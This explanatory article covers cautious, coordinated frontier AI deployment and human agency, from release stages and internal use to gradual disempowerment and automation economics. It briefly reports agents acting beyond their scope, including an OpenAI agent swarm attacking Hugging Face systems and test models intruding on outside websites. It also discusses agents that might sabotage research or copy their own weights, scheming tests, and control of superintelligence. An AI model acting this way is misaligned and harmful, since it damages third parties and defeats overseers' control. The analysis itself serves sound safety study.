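# Coordinated and cautious deployment of advanced AI while preserving human agency

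## What would it mean to roll out advanced AI cautiously and together?

Coordinated and cautious deployment of advanced AI is a proposal that the companies building the most capable AI models introduce them gradually, with safeguards in place before each step, and accept shared limits so that none of them gains by skipping the safeguards. The aim is for people to keep control of their lives, work and institutions as AI models become able to do more of what people do. Companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached are called frontier developers, and in 2026 they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proposed limits on the pace or level of AI capability, but no law yet imposed them.

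Caution and coordination are separate requirements. A developer can be cautious alone by holding back a model that its rivals would have sold, but it may lose customers as a result. Shared limits are meant to remove that disadvantage.

### From training run to general release

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text and other data. This stage, called pre-training, sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The developer then trains the model further, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. After staff test the model, the developer deploys it internally, which Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, defines as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". A small team may get access first and the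 whole company later. The developer then opens the model to a limited set of outside users and finally, on general release, to anyone who signs up. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that writes guidance for developers, recommends roughly this order: begin development on a small scale, test and fix problems internally, then try the model in limited experimental settings before considering full deployment.

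A developer can wait at any of these steps, and Anthropic waited at four of them in the autumn of 2026. It delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and pushed back the full internal deployment of another model. It adopted a 14-day waiting period during which staff may not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times reported all four in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), relying largely on the word of chief executive Dario Amodei, whose company had listed its shares that same month. The effect of the release pause is hard to tell because it depends largely on what Anthropic counts as a new frontier model. The company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its top lines, according to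 Scripps News in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

A developer can restrict access to a model rather than delay its release. Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* distinguishes several types of release, including those limited to internal staff and a few outside testers, and research releases meant to share knowledge rather than serve customers. Most commercial models run on machines that the developer controls, and customers reach them through an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer can then limit what the model will do, monitor how people use it, or cut off a user's access.

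A developer can withdraw a model only while no one else has the weights. Once the developer publishes them, anyone can run and alter the resulting open-weight model, and no one can recall it. Theft has much the same effect, which is one reason Anthropic said its six-week delay was partly meant to improve the protection of its weights, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Withdrawing a model also does not remove a successor it has already helped to build.

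Many developers have written policies that set out in advance when they would stop development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that these policies often include commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready, and schedules for testing during training and before and after deployment. Another edition, which covers twelve companies, begins with the capability threshold, on which most of these policies rely. This is a measured level of ability that a model may pass only if stated safeguards are in place. However, each company wrote its own policy and decides whether its own model has reached a threshold.

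### Why limits on public release are not enough

Frontier developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with abilities relevant to offensive hacking, which the company used internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

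A lot can go wrong before an AI model is released, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse by insiders, theft of the model, and harmful actions by the model itself. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns about agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent used inside an AI developer could sabotage further AI research or copy its own weights to outside machines, perhaps during training.

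In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI stated that models at or approaching "Critical", a capability level in its safety framework, need additional safeguards during development, whether or not the company ever releases them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research's primer on internal deployment, goes further. It recommends that safety policies explicitly cover internal deployment and include tests for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) before anyone in the company starts using the model.

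Internal use matters most for the pace of AI because of the work that the models do there. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies. Some of that code goes into training the next models. If those models are better at research, they shorten the time to the ones after them. Using AI models to build better AI models is called recursive self-improvement, or full recursive self-improvement when no human takes part.

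The best outside measurement of the loop so far comes from an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a composite index of benchmarks have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed most of it to AI. People still direct the research, and the models work largely as assistants. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. Either people misjudge their own speed-up, or faster individual work leads to a much smaller increase in the rate at which models improve, and probably both are true.

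Outsiders are seriously limited in how far they can check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. In a response reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the ground that the details would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but the public has METR's judgement on the causes and little of the material behind it. The investigation also covered only one company.

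Even so, it revealed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that the acceleration is visible only when the chart includes these internal models.

If a law kept every new model from the public for three months but left internal use alone, a developer in Anthropic's position would, at METR's central estimate, use that time to make almost six months of progress at the old rate. Customers, journalists and legislators would meanwhile be looking at an older model. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against release delays because a wide gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand the technology and react to it. The essay adds that a model capable of seizing power would do its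 damage before its public release. It illustrates this with a fictional scenario, which is weak evidence, but the argument about the gap does not depend on it. Limits meant to affect the pace of AI have to apply earlier, at the start of training or when a model begins to work on its successors.

This was a specialists' topic until 2026, when two developments made it urgent. First, AI was carrying out a growing share of AI research; Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dates a drastic acceleration to roughly that summer. Second, developers' agents acted outside the scope they had been given in a series of incidents. In the gravest, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no one had asked them to and the targets had nothing to do with their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Since July, Anthropic,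 OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test took steps their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden, including intrusions into outside websites, according to Tahiti Infos, in *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm just as badly behaved but more capable could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presents this as his opinion, not a calculation, and he has a commercial stake in the rules that might follow. The reports of the incidents are more reliable, since the companies involved had little to gain from admitting them.

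### Three meanings of "coordinated"

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed slower development. "Slow" could mean at least three different things, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it remained to be seen whether the leaders agreed on a meaning.

Developers could adopt common safety standards. Each would have to meet the same conditions before training, internal use or release, but could otherwise go as fast as it liked. A developer with excellent safeguards might hardly slow down. A common standard would take away the advantage of cutting corners. OpenAI describes working without one. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other developers were following comparable rules.

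Under common timing, developers agree on a rate of progress or on a delay, such as a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to develop the next. The delay applies even to a developer that has passed every test. This approach is usually called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work and society can keep up. Amodei separates timing from standards when he asks companies in democratic countries for common safety standards "as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

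Under a common ceiling, developers agree not to exceed a set level of capability for the time being, however long they have waited and however good their safeguards look. OpenAI has proposed limits of this kind on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. It reasons that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what its makers intend, if it is vastly beyond their understanding. The ceiling could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI also proposes capability thresholds that a developer may pass once it has shown sufficient safeguards, but those belong with the safety standards.

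Each arrangement requires different knowledge about rival companies. A shared safety standard requires someone to inspect each company's safeguards. Shared timing requires someone to know when each company finished a model and what it has used the model for since. A ceiling on capability requires everyone to accept the same measure of capability. Companies can sincerely endorse "coordination" while having incompatible arrangements in mind.

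### Three kinds of human agency

Human agency is people's ability to form their own aims, act on them and change the course of events, alone or together. Disempowerment is the loss of that influence, whether or not anyone intends it. Both terms cover several things that AI could affect quite differently.

The most familiar kind of human agency is a person's control over their own choices, such as what to believe, whom to live with, and which medical treatment to accept. An AI assistant may increase this control by giving good advice and doing tedious work, or reduce it by steering the person or making decisions they no longer keep track of.

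Another is economic. An employer who needs workers has to pay them and accept some of their demands, and a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep wage-earners reasonably content. People whose labour nobody needs may still be comfortable if someone chooses to support them, but they lose the bargaining power that came from being able to withhold their work. OpenAI's list of what AI development must preserve includes individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its future, but not this bargaining power. Amodei does count serious economic disruption among the risks of AI.

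Collective control is the ability of electorates, legislatures, courts and other institutions to understand what is happening, make decisions about it and reverse those decisions later. This includes decisions about AI itself. Amodei argues that society must have a say in how people use AI and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation.

One kind of agency can grow while another shrinks. Someone with an excellent AI assistant might get more of what they want every day while their wages fall and their member of parliament votes on budgets that no human has understood. Conversely, a country in full control of its institutions could vote for strict limits on AI and so deny individuals tools they would have chosen to use.

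The arrangements that developers might agree on also protect these kinds of agency unequally. A safety standard guards against dangerous or uncontrolled AI but leaves bargaining power to the market, so a model could pass every safety test and then take over most of the paid work in accountancy. Shared timing would give workers, schools and legislatures longer to adjust, but the outcome would be the same. A ceiling on capability might do more, depending on how high it is set. OpenAI's version concerns how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, so a model well within the limit could already be better than most people at their jobs.

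## Why keep people in charge if AI might decide better?

Suppose an AI model diagnoses a disease correctly in 95 cases out of 100, while doctors manage 90. A hospital that requires a human to decide then misdiagnoses five more patients in every hundred, and its rule harms those patients. AI can also help people do more. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer can ask an assistant to explain a contract before signing it. OpenAI gives human empowerment as its reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

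Anyone who wants to keep people in charge has to show that something outweighs these losses. Of the four main arguments for this, only the one about correcting errors depends on AI making mistakes. The other three would apply even to AI that worked exactly as its makers intended.

### Self-direction is valuable in itself

1. Forming one's own aims and acting on them is part of a good life, whatever the results.
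2. A person who leaves those choices to an AI has less of this, even if the AI chooses well.
3. So people have a reason to make their own choices even where an AI would choose better.

Most people accept, in some form, that people should keep control of certain decisions even if AI might decide better. Few would let a flawless matching algorithm pick their spouse without asking them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that each person has to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for a user's may disempower that user, even if its intentions are good.

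The claim about delegation is too broad, though. People constantly hand over choices and often lose nothing they care about. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They judge deference by whether a person ends up with false beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically their own, or actions that conflict with their values, rather than treating it as harmful in itself. By that test, someone who lets an AI choose their pension fund may be as self-directed as before. The argument supports letting people decide what to delegate, even if they delegate a lot.

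The value of self-direction is a weak reason to keep people in charge of decisions about others. A benefits officer may like using her own judgement, but that does not justify giving a claimant the wrong answer. A patient may refuse the treatment that an AI recommends because it is his body, but his doctor needs some other reason to ignore the recommendation.

### Measuring agency in conversations with AI

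To estimate how often assistants put this kind of agency at risk, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the assistant would distort the user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements in the user's place, or take over actions that ought to express the user's values. The ratings mostly concern the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values.

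The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed some moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, then apparently sent them unchanged.

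Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, often with regret. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets sending a message may not tell the assistant.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Training a model on such ratings alone might teach it to disempower users more. The results were less worrying when the researchers used a standard Anthropic preference model, which scores responses during training, to pick among answers to 360 prompts written to invite overreach. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. In the rated sample, conversations with disempowerment potential became more common between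 late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the assistant, its users, or the kind of person who leaves a rating had changed.

Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the study covers only that company's product. The stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose test on a four-level scale. The study also doesn't compare AI advice with human advice, although people also get friends to write their break-up messages. The figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

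Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI assistants in *HumanAgencyBench*. They used one OpenAI model to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours, and another to mark the assistants' replies against a list of faults.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
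| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and says they will act on it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer without the answer itself | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

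No developer's models did well on every measure. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% at leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8% for xAI's, but they scored lowest at respecting unusual values. Newer models were not reliably better. Three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to assistants in late 2026.

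Some of the marking is contestable. An assistant loses marks for making a major decision even when the user has asked it to, although Sharma and colleagues would want to know whether the user's values suffered. The 468 people whom Sturgeon and colleagues paid to rate a sample of replies often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a typical rater scored 0.32 against the average of the others, and the AI marker scored 0.58 against the human average. The failure to encourage learning is harder to dispute, because users explicitly asked for help without the answer and the typical reply gave it anyway.

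Neither study can show how AI is affecting society as a whole, because Sharma and colleagues examine individual conversations and Sturgeon and colleagues test single replies to simulated users. Neither method would capture workers whose employers no longer need them. Every assistant could score 100% on Sturgeon and colleagues' test while ministries and companies were handing their decisions to AI. Voters could also remain firmly in control of a country where people rely heavily on their assistants.

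### People must be able to correct an AI's errors

1. An AI that decides better than people on average still makes mistakes, some of them serious.
2. The fault behind a mistake can also keep that AI, and others trained like it, from recognising it.
3. People can correct such a mistake only if they can notice it and have the power to reverse it.
4. So people should keep the ability to check AI decisions and undo them.

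The risk of repeated errors should persuade even someone who cares only about results to keep people in charge. A doctor's blind spot harms her own patients, but a widely used model has the same blind spot in every hospital that runs it. Other copies of the model may miss the resulting errors because they share the blind spot. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a swarm of them took part.

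Human correction can introduce errors, because people also overrule decisions that were right. Suppose an AI errs in 2 cases out of 100. A reviewer who catches one of those errors but overturns two correct decisions raises the total to three. Checking every decision is therefore sometimes worse than checking none. The argument for human correction is much stronger where a single error could be enormous or irreversible. It also supports keeping people able to withdraw a model or change its instructions once they see a pattern of mistakes, even if they do not approve each decision.

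People can correct an AI's mistakes only if they notice them. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted false beliefs with an AI assistant's encouragement kept believing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that across the economy, AI will do so much work, so quickly, that close human oversight may be ineffective. How well human reviewers do in practice is an empirical question, but if that prediction is right, people could lose the ability to correct AI without ever deciding to give it up.

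### People who are no longer needed lose their leverage

1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people largely because they need their labour, taxes, spending and cooperation.
2. AI could come to supply most of what these institutions need.
3. Institutions that need people less will serve them less, and competition will punish those that hold out.
4. So people should keep institutions dependent on them, or secure some other hold over them first.

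Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest version of this argument. They describe "gradual disempowerment", in which humans lose influence through the ordinary choices of companies, officials and consumers, with no AI rebellion. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because institutions cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence gives people much of their influence, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

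The argument starts with the economy. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so production broadly follows their wishes. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. But AI may compete for nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to.

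A company that insists on close human oversight would lose business to one that does not. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that have few equivalents for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, they stop training in it, which makes the takeover more likely. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so good pay in the early years would not prove safety.

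People might then stay rich by today's standards, living on investments or state payments, while directing an ever smaller share of the economy. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that workers will probably face competition from people who use AI before they face it from AI alone. If those people let the AI's values replace their own and still outperform everyone else, work could drift away from human values while humans still hold the jobs. This is a conjecture, and they did not test it with their conversation data.

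The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with their communities. AI can write, spread and select ideas without that limit, and can try out persuasive variations faster than people learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posts about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the character with a little prompting. The harm was small, and a single case is weak evidence for a change in how culture evolves.

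The case for keeping people in charge is stronger for the state. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. AI could generate tax revenue through company profits, do much of the surveillance and fighting, and help draft and interpret the law. Governments would then need people less, and election results might gradually lose influence even if elections continued.

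Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to restrain the others can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it relieves poverty, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them. They concede that no one has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual human disempowerment. They expect limits on the use of AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because whoever ignores the limits gains an advantage.

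*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens' work. Its rulers gain little from schools or fair courts because their income doesn't depend on them, and many such countries have rich governments and poor populations. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that live on income from AI to face the same incentive more strongly, because AI keeps improving and does not run out. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A steep rise in that share, together with a fall in taxes on wages, would be an early sign that Drago and Laine were right.

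The history of oil states supports a weaker conclusion, that resource income changes what rulers have reason to do but the outcome also depends on the institutions already in place. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. But by 2010 child deaths per thousand births had fallen to 9 in Oman and only to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog explain such differences partly by the threat of revolt, which pushed some rulers to buy support with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect anyone from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its people have shared in the wealth. If the comparison holds for AI, countries should strengthen their political institutions before governments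 stop relying on people's work for revenue.

Pensioners are a problem for the strict claim that states look after people only because they need their work. Most pensioners do no paid work, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs. That answer can't yet be tested, because every country still needs workers.

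### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues and to a similar scenario, Jedlička (2026) objects that both consider only the feedback that speeds up the loss of control. People also notice what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 the union of American screenwriters fought for rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier generations. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may absorb the shock better than the United States because it has stronger labour protections, so he thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

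Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* gives resistance little room. However, his examples assume that people have leverage, which is the point in dispute. Screenwriters can strike to some effect because studios need scripts, and he grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His reply works best for the years in which employers and governments still need people, when workers and voters could bargain for protections that would continue once their work and support were no longer needed. It is also not very comforting, since he predicts serious social conflict instead of a quiet decline.

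A different reason for confidence is that new technology spreads slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) classes AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping its control. In slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, using it in products, and the spread of those products, and he points to a big gap between AI models and useful products. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course, summarises it as arguing that change will be gradual, over decades, and that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control. A government that agreed could mostly adapt its current rules, while one that disagreed might have to build new institutions.

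Slow adoption does not by itself refute Kulveit and colleagues, because their scenario is also gradual. The dispute is over whether people would use the time to keep their influence or get used to losing it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Adoption is also uneven. A hospital or a tax office may take many years to reorganise around AI, but by Amodei's account, models were already writing most of the code at AI companies by June 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism is therefore easier to share about hospitals than about AI companies.

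### What people cannot understand they cannot control

1. People control an AI only if they can tell when to stop or redirect it.
2. They could not tell this about an AI vastly beyond their understanding.
3. Giving the AI the right aims would not give people that understanding.
4. So people could lose control of such an AI even if it were aligned.

OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence are based on this argument. In a post on 30 November 2026, which NDTV Profit (2026) reproduced, chief executive Sam Altman expected progress to depend first on alignment and on monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing). But he expected that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming.

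People already control many things they do not understand. A minister cannot check a nuclear engineer's calculations, but she can ask another engineer, look at the plant's safety record and dismiss whoever runs it badly. The argument therefore applies only when the gap is so wide that no human expert could help her, and she would have to consult another AI whose answer she could not check either. OpenAI does not say how wide the gap would have to be.

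An aligned AI might also explain its plans honestly and stop when told to. People would then keep a veto, which is worth having. But an explanation simple enough for them to follow would have to omit a great deal, and the AI would choose what to omit.

Someone who cares only about results may still wonder why losing control of a perfectly aligned AI would be bad. The argument from understanding cannot answer this on its own. It has to rely on either the value of self-direction or the need to correct errors, since people who cannot follow what an AI does are badly placed to confirm that it is perfectly aligned. A government might, for example, let such an AI run its electricity grid but keep the right to switch it off. If half the capital lost power one night, ministers could use the switch, but they could not tell whether the outage was a fault or part of a repair that would prevent a worse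 outage.

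## Is meaningful work worth protecting, and will the market protect it?

Someone who loses a job loses pay and the leverage that workers have while employers and governments need them. They may also lose things that no replacement income would restore. In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the philosophers Gheaus and Herzog name four of these: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition.

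Excellence means developing a skill and producing good results with it. Social contribution means doing something useful for others. Community means working with others on fairly free and equal terms, and recognition means being esteemed by others for what one does. A job can provide some of these goods without the rest. A gravedigger who works alone makes an important contribution but has no community, while a group making cheap decorations may have each other's company and little else. Automation can therefore remove one good and leave another. A translator who now corrects machine drafts still serves her readers, but she may stop getting better at translating.

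Gheaus and Herzog think these goods are a matter of justice because most people want at least some of them and cannot buy them. If a job ruins someone's clothes, the employer can pay for new ones, but money does not make up for never having the chance to master anything. Full-time work also leaves people little time to find these goods outside their jobs, especially if they look after children or elderly parents.

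Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* describes the philosopher Michael Sandel's view that much of the anger behind populism comes from working people's sense that prestige, as well as money, goes to those who manage money instead of those who produce valuable goods. If he is right, cash payments to displaced workers would address only part of their grievance.

### Do people need jobs to have these goods?

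Plenty of jobs offer none of the four goods, and Gheaus and Herzog accept that some jobs damage people's health or subject them to a bullying manager. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher makes the much stronger claim that paid work is bad for most people because of how labour markets are organised, and that a few better employers would not fix it. He says that employers have too much power over workers' lives, many jobs are insecure, the rewards are unfair, and work takes up time and attention even after hours. Danaher therefore welcomes the automation of work, provided that people find worthwhile things to do instead. One of his suggestions is games, in a broad sense that includes any pursuit people take up for its own sake.

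Danaher's complaints are mostly about the terms of employment, whereas the four goods come from the activity and the people around it. A nurse may hate her rota and still be proud of how her patients recover. If a machine took her job, she would be free of the rota but would no longer have patients to care for. Whether she ended up better off would depend on what she could find outside work.

Gheaus and Herzog do not claim that the goods of work require a paid job, and much care work is already unpaid. If people worked much shorter hours, they could pursue these goods in their free time. A basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone, would also let them leave jobs that lacked these goods.

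Some of the goods of work would be easier to find outside employment than others. People still study chess although computers have beaten the best players for decades, so excellence does not require being better than a machine. Choirs and sports clubs offer community, although Gheaus and Herzog think sustained work on a joint project is a distinctive experience. Recognition is harder to replace because most people have far more opportunities to earn it in employment than anywhere else.

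Social contribution is the most difficult because someone else has to need what a person does. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which technology can do everything better than people. Jobs would disappear, and many things people do in their free time would lose their point, since a machine could also teach their children and choose better presents. Bostrom suggests that people could set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do, and that some tasks would still matter because others want a particular person to do them. An AI might write a better wedding speech than the bride's brother, but the guests want to hear from him. Such contributions are real, but they mostly benefit people one already knows.

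That would be a serious loss if *Good Work*, a reply to Gheaus and Herzog, is right about why people value work. It argues that in most cases people want work, and the self-realisation that comes with it, only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. On that view, a laid-off nurse who becomes an excellent golfer has not replaced what she lost. But Bostrom's world does not exist yet. Hospitals and schools still need staff, and most people still need the wage, so for now a good job is the most practical way for many of them to get these goods.

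### Why firms may automate too much

Defenders of free labour markets argue that people can already choose the goods they want from work. Someone who values friendly colleagues can accept lower pay to work with them, and an employer who makes a job miserable will have to pay more to fill it. Gheaus and Herzog reply that this works only for people who can easily leave their jobs. A worker with a mortgage, a family and few other offers may have to stay when an employer automates the interesting parts of the job.

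Automation can also reduce what workers earn as a group, even when it makes the economy richer. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to labour or to capital (machines and software). Automation has a displacement effect, because capital takes over tasks that people used to do. It also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production can lead firms to expand and hire more people for the remaining tasks. Technology that creates new tasks in which people have an advantage has a reinstatement effect, bringing work back to labour.

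Automation on its own always reduces labour's share of what the economy produces, but total pay may rise or fall:

total pay = labour's share × output

Suppose workers receive 60% of output worth $100 million, and automation cuts their share to 54%. Output has to grow by about 11% to keep total pay at $60 million. Total pay rises to $64.8 million if output grows by 20%, but falls to $55.6 million if it grows by 3%.

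Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that "so-so" technology, which is just good enough to replace people but hardly improves productivity, can be worse for workers than more impressive machines. If a company replaces its receptionists with a telephone system that saves it very little money, the receptionists lose their jobs and nobody becomes much richer.

New tasks for workers have offset displacement by automation in the past, but not at a constant rate. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their paper to slower productivity growth, slower creation of new tasks and faster displacement, especially in manufacturing. Their data end before ChatGPT, so the trend was already unfavourable to workers, and AI would have to reverse it for new tasks to keep up with displacement.

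In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI developers and their customers have too much incentive to automate work and too little to augment workers. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task can be done. Managers find it easier to replace a person with a machine than to redesign a business, and labour is the largest cost for almost every company. Lawmakers have added to the incentive to automate by taxing labour more heavily than equipment. The trap is that people replaced by machines also lose the power to insist on a different course.

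Employers do not bear all the harm caused by replacing people. When a worker cannot find another job, Brynjolfsson notes, the harm spreads to the community, sometimes through crime and addiction. The employer's accounts also omit the four goods, so a manager who closes a department sees the savings in wages but not the loss of the friendships and skills that end with it.

Brynjolfsson also argues that automation alone creates less value than it seems. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and about 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Economists often use the term pro-worker AI for systems that make workers' skills more valuable or create new tasks for them.

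Pro-worker AI is hard to identify. Software that lets one accountant do the work of two augments her, but it may also put her colleague out of work. Whether it does depends largely on how much more accounting customers buy when the price falls. Jet engines made pilots much more productive, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. The argument also assumes that people will be better than AI at the new tasks. Brynjolfsson cites his earlier finding that, among 950 occupations, there were none in which machine learning could do every task, but that work predates the AI agents of 2026.

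### When automation pays only because of tax

An example illustrates Brynjolfsson's point about tax. A firm can pay a worker $50,000 a year or run a machine that does the same work for $55,000. The tax rates below are illustrative, not taken from the US tax code.

| Yearly cost to the firm | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| With 25% tax on labour and 5% on equipment | $62,500 | $57,750 |
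| With 15% tax on both | $57,500 | $63,250 |

With unequal taxes, the machine saves the firm $4,750 a year and costs the government $9,750 in revenue. Together they are $5,000 worse off, which is how much more the machine costs before tax. The loss is larger if the worker doesn't immediately find another job at the same pay. At these rates, the firm would replace her with any machine costing less than about $59,500, even though she is cheaper before tax whenever the machine costs more than $50,000.

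The real gap may be smaller than the gap in headline rates, since some taxes on labour pay for pensions and insurance that workers value. But this kind of automation wastes money even if the worker hated her job, so people can object to it without believing that work is meaningful.

### Which tasks do workers want to hand over?

Many workers would welcome some automation. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about tasks they did on a computer. After a recorded interview about their work, participants considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their job, then rated how much they wanted AI to do that task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

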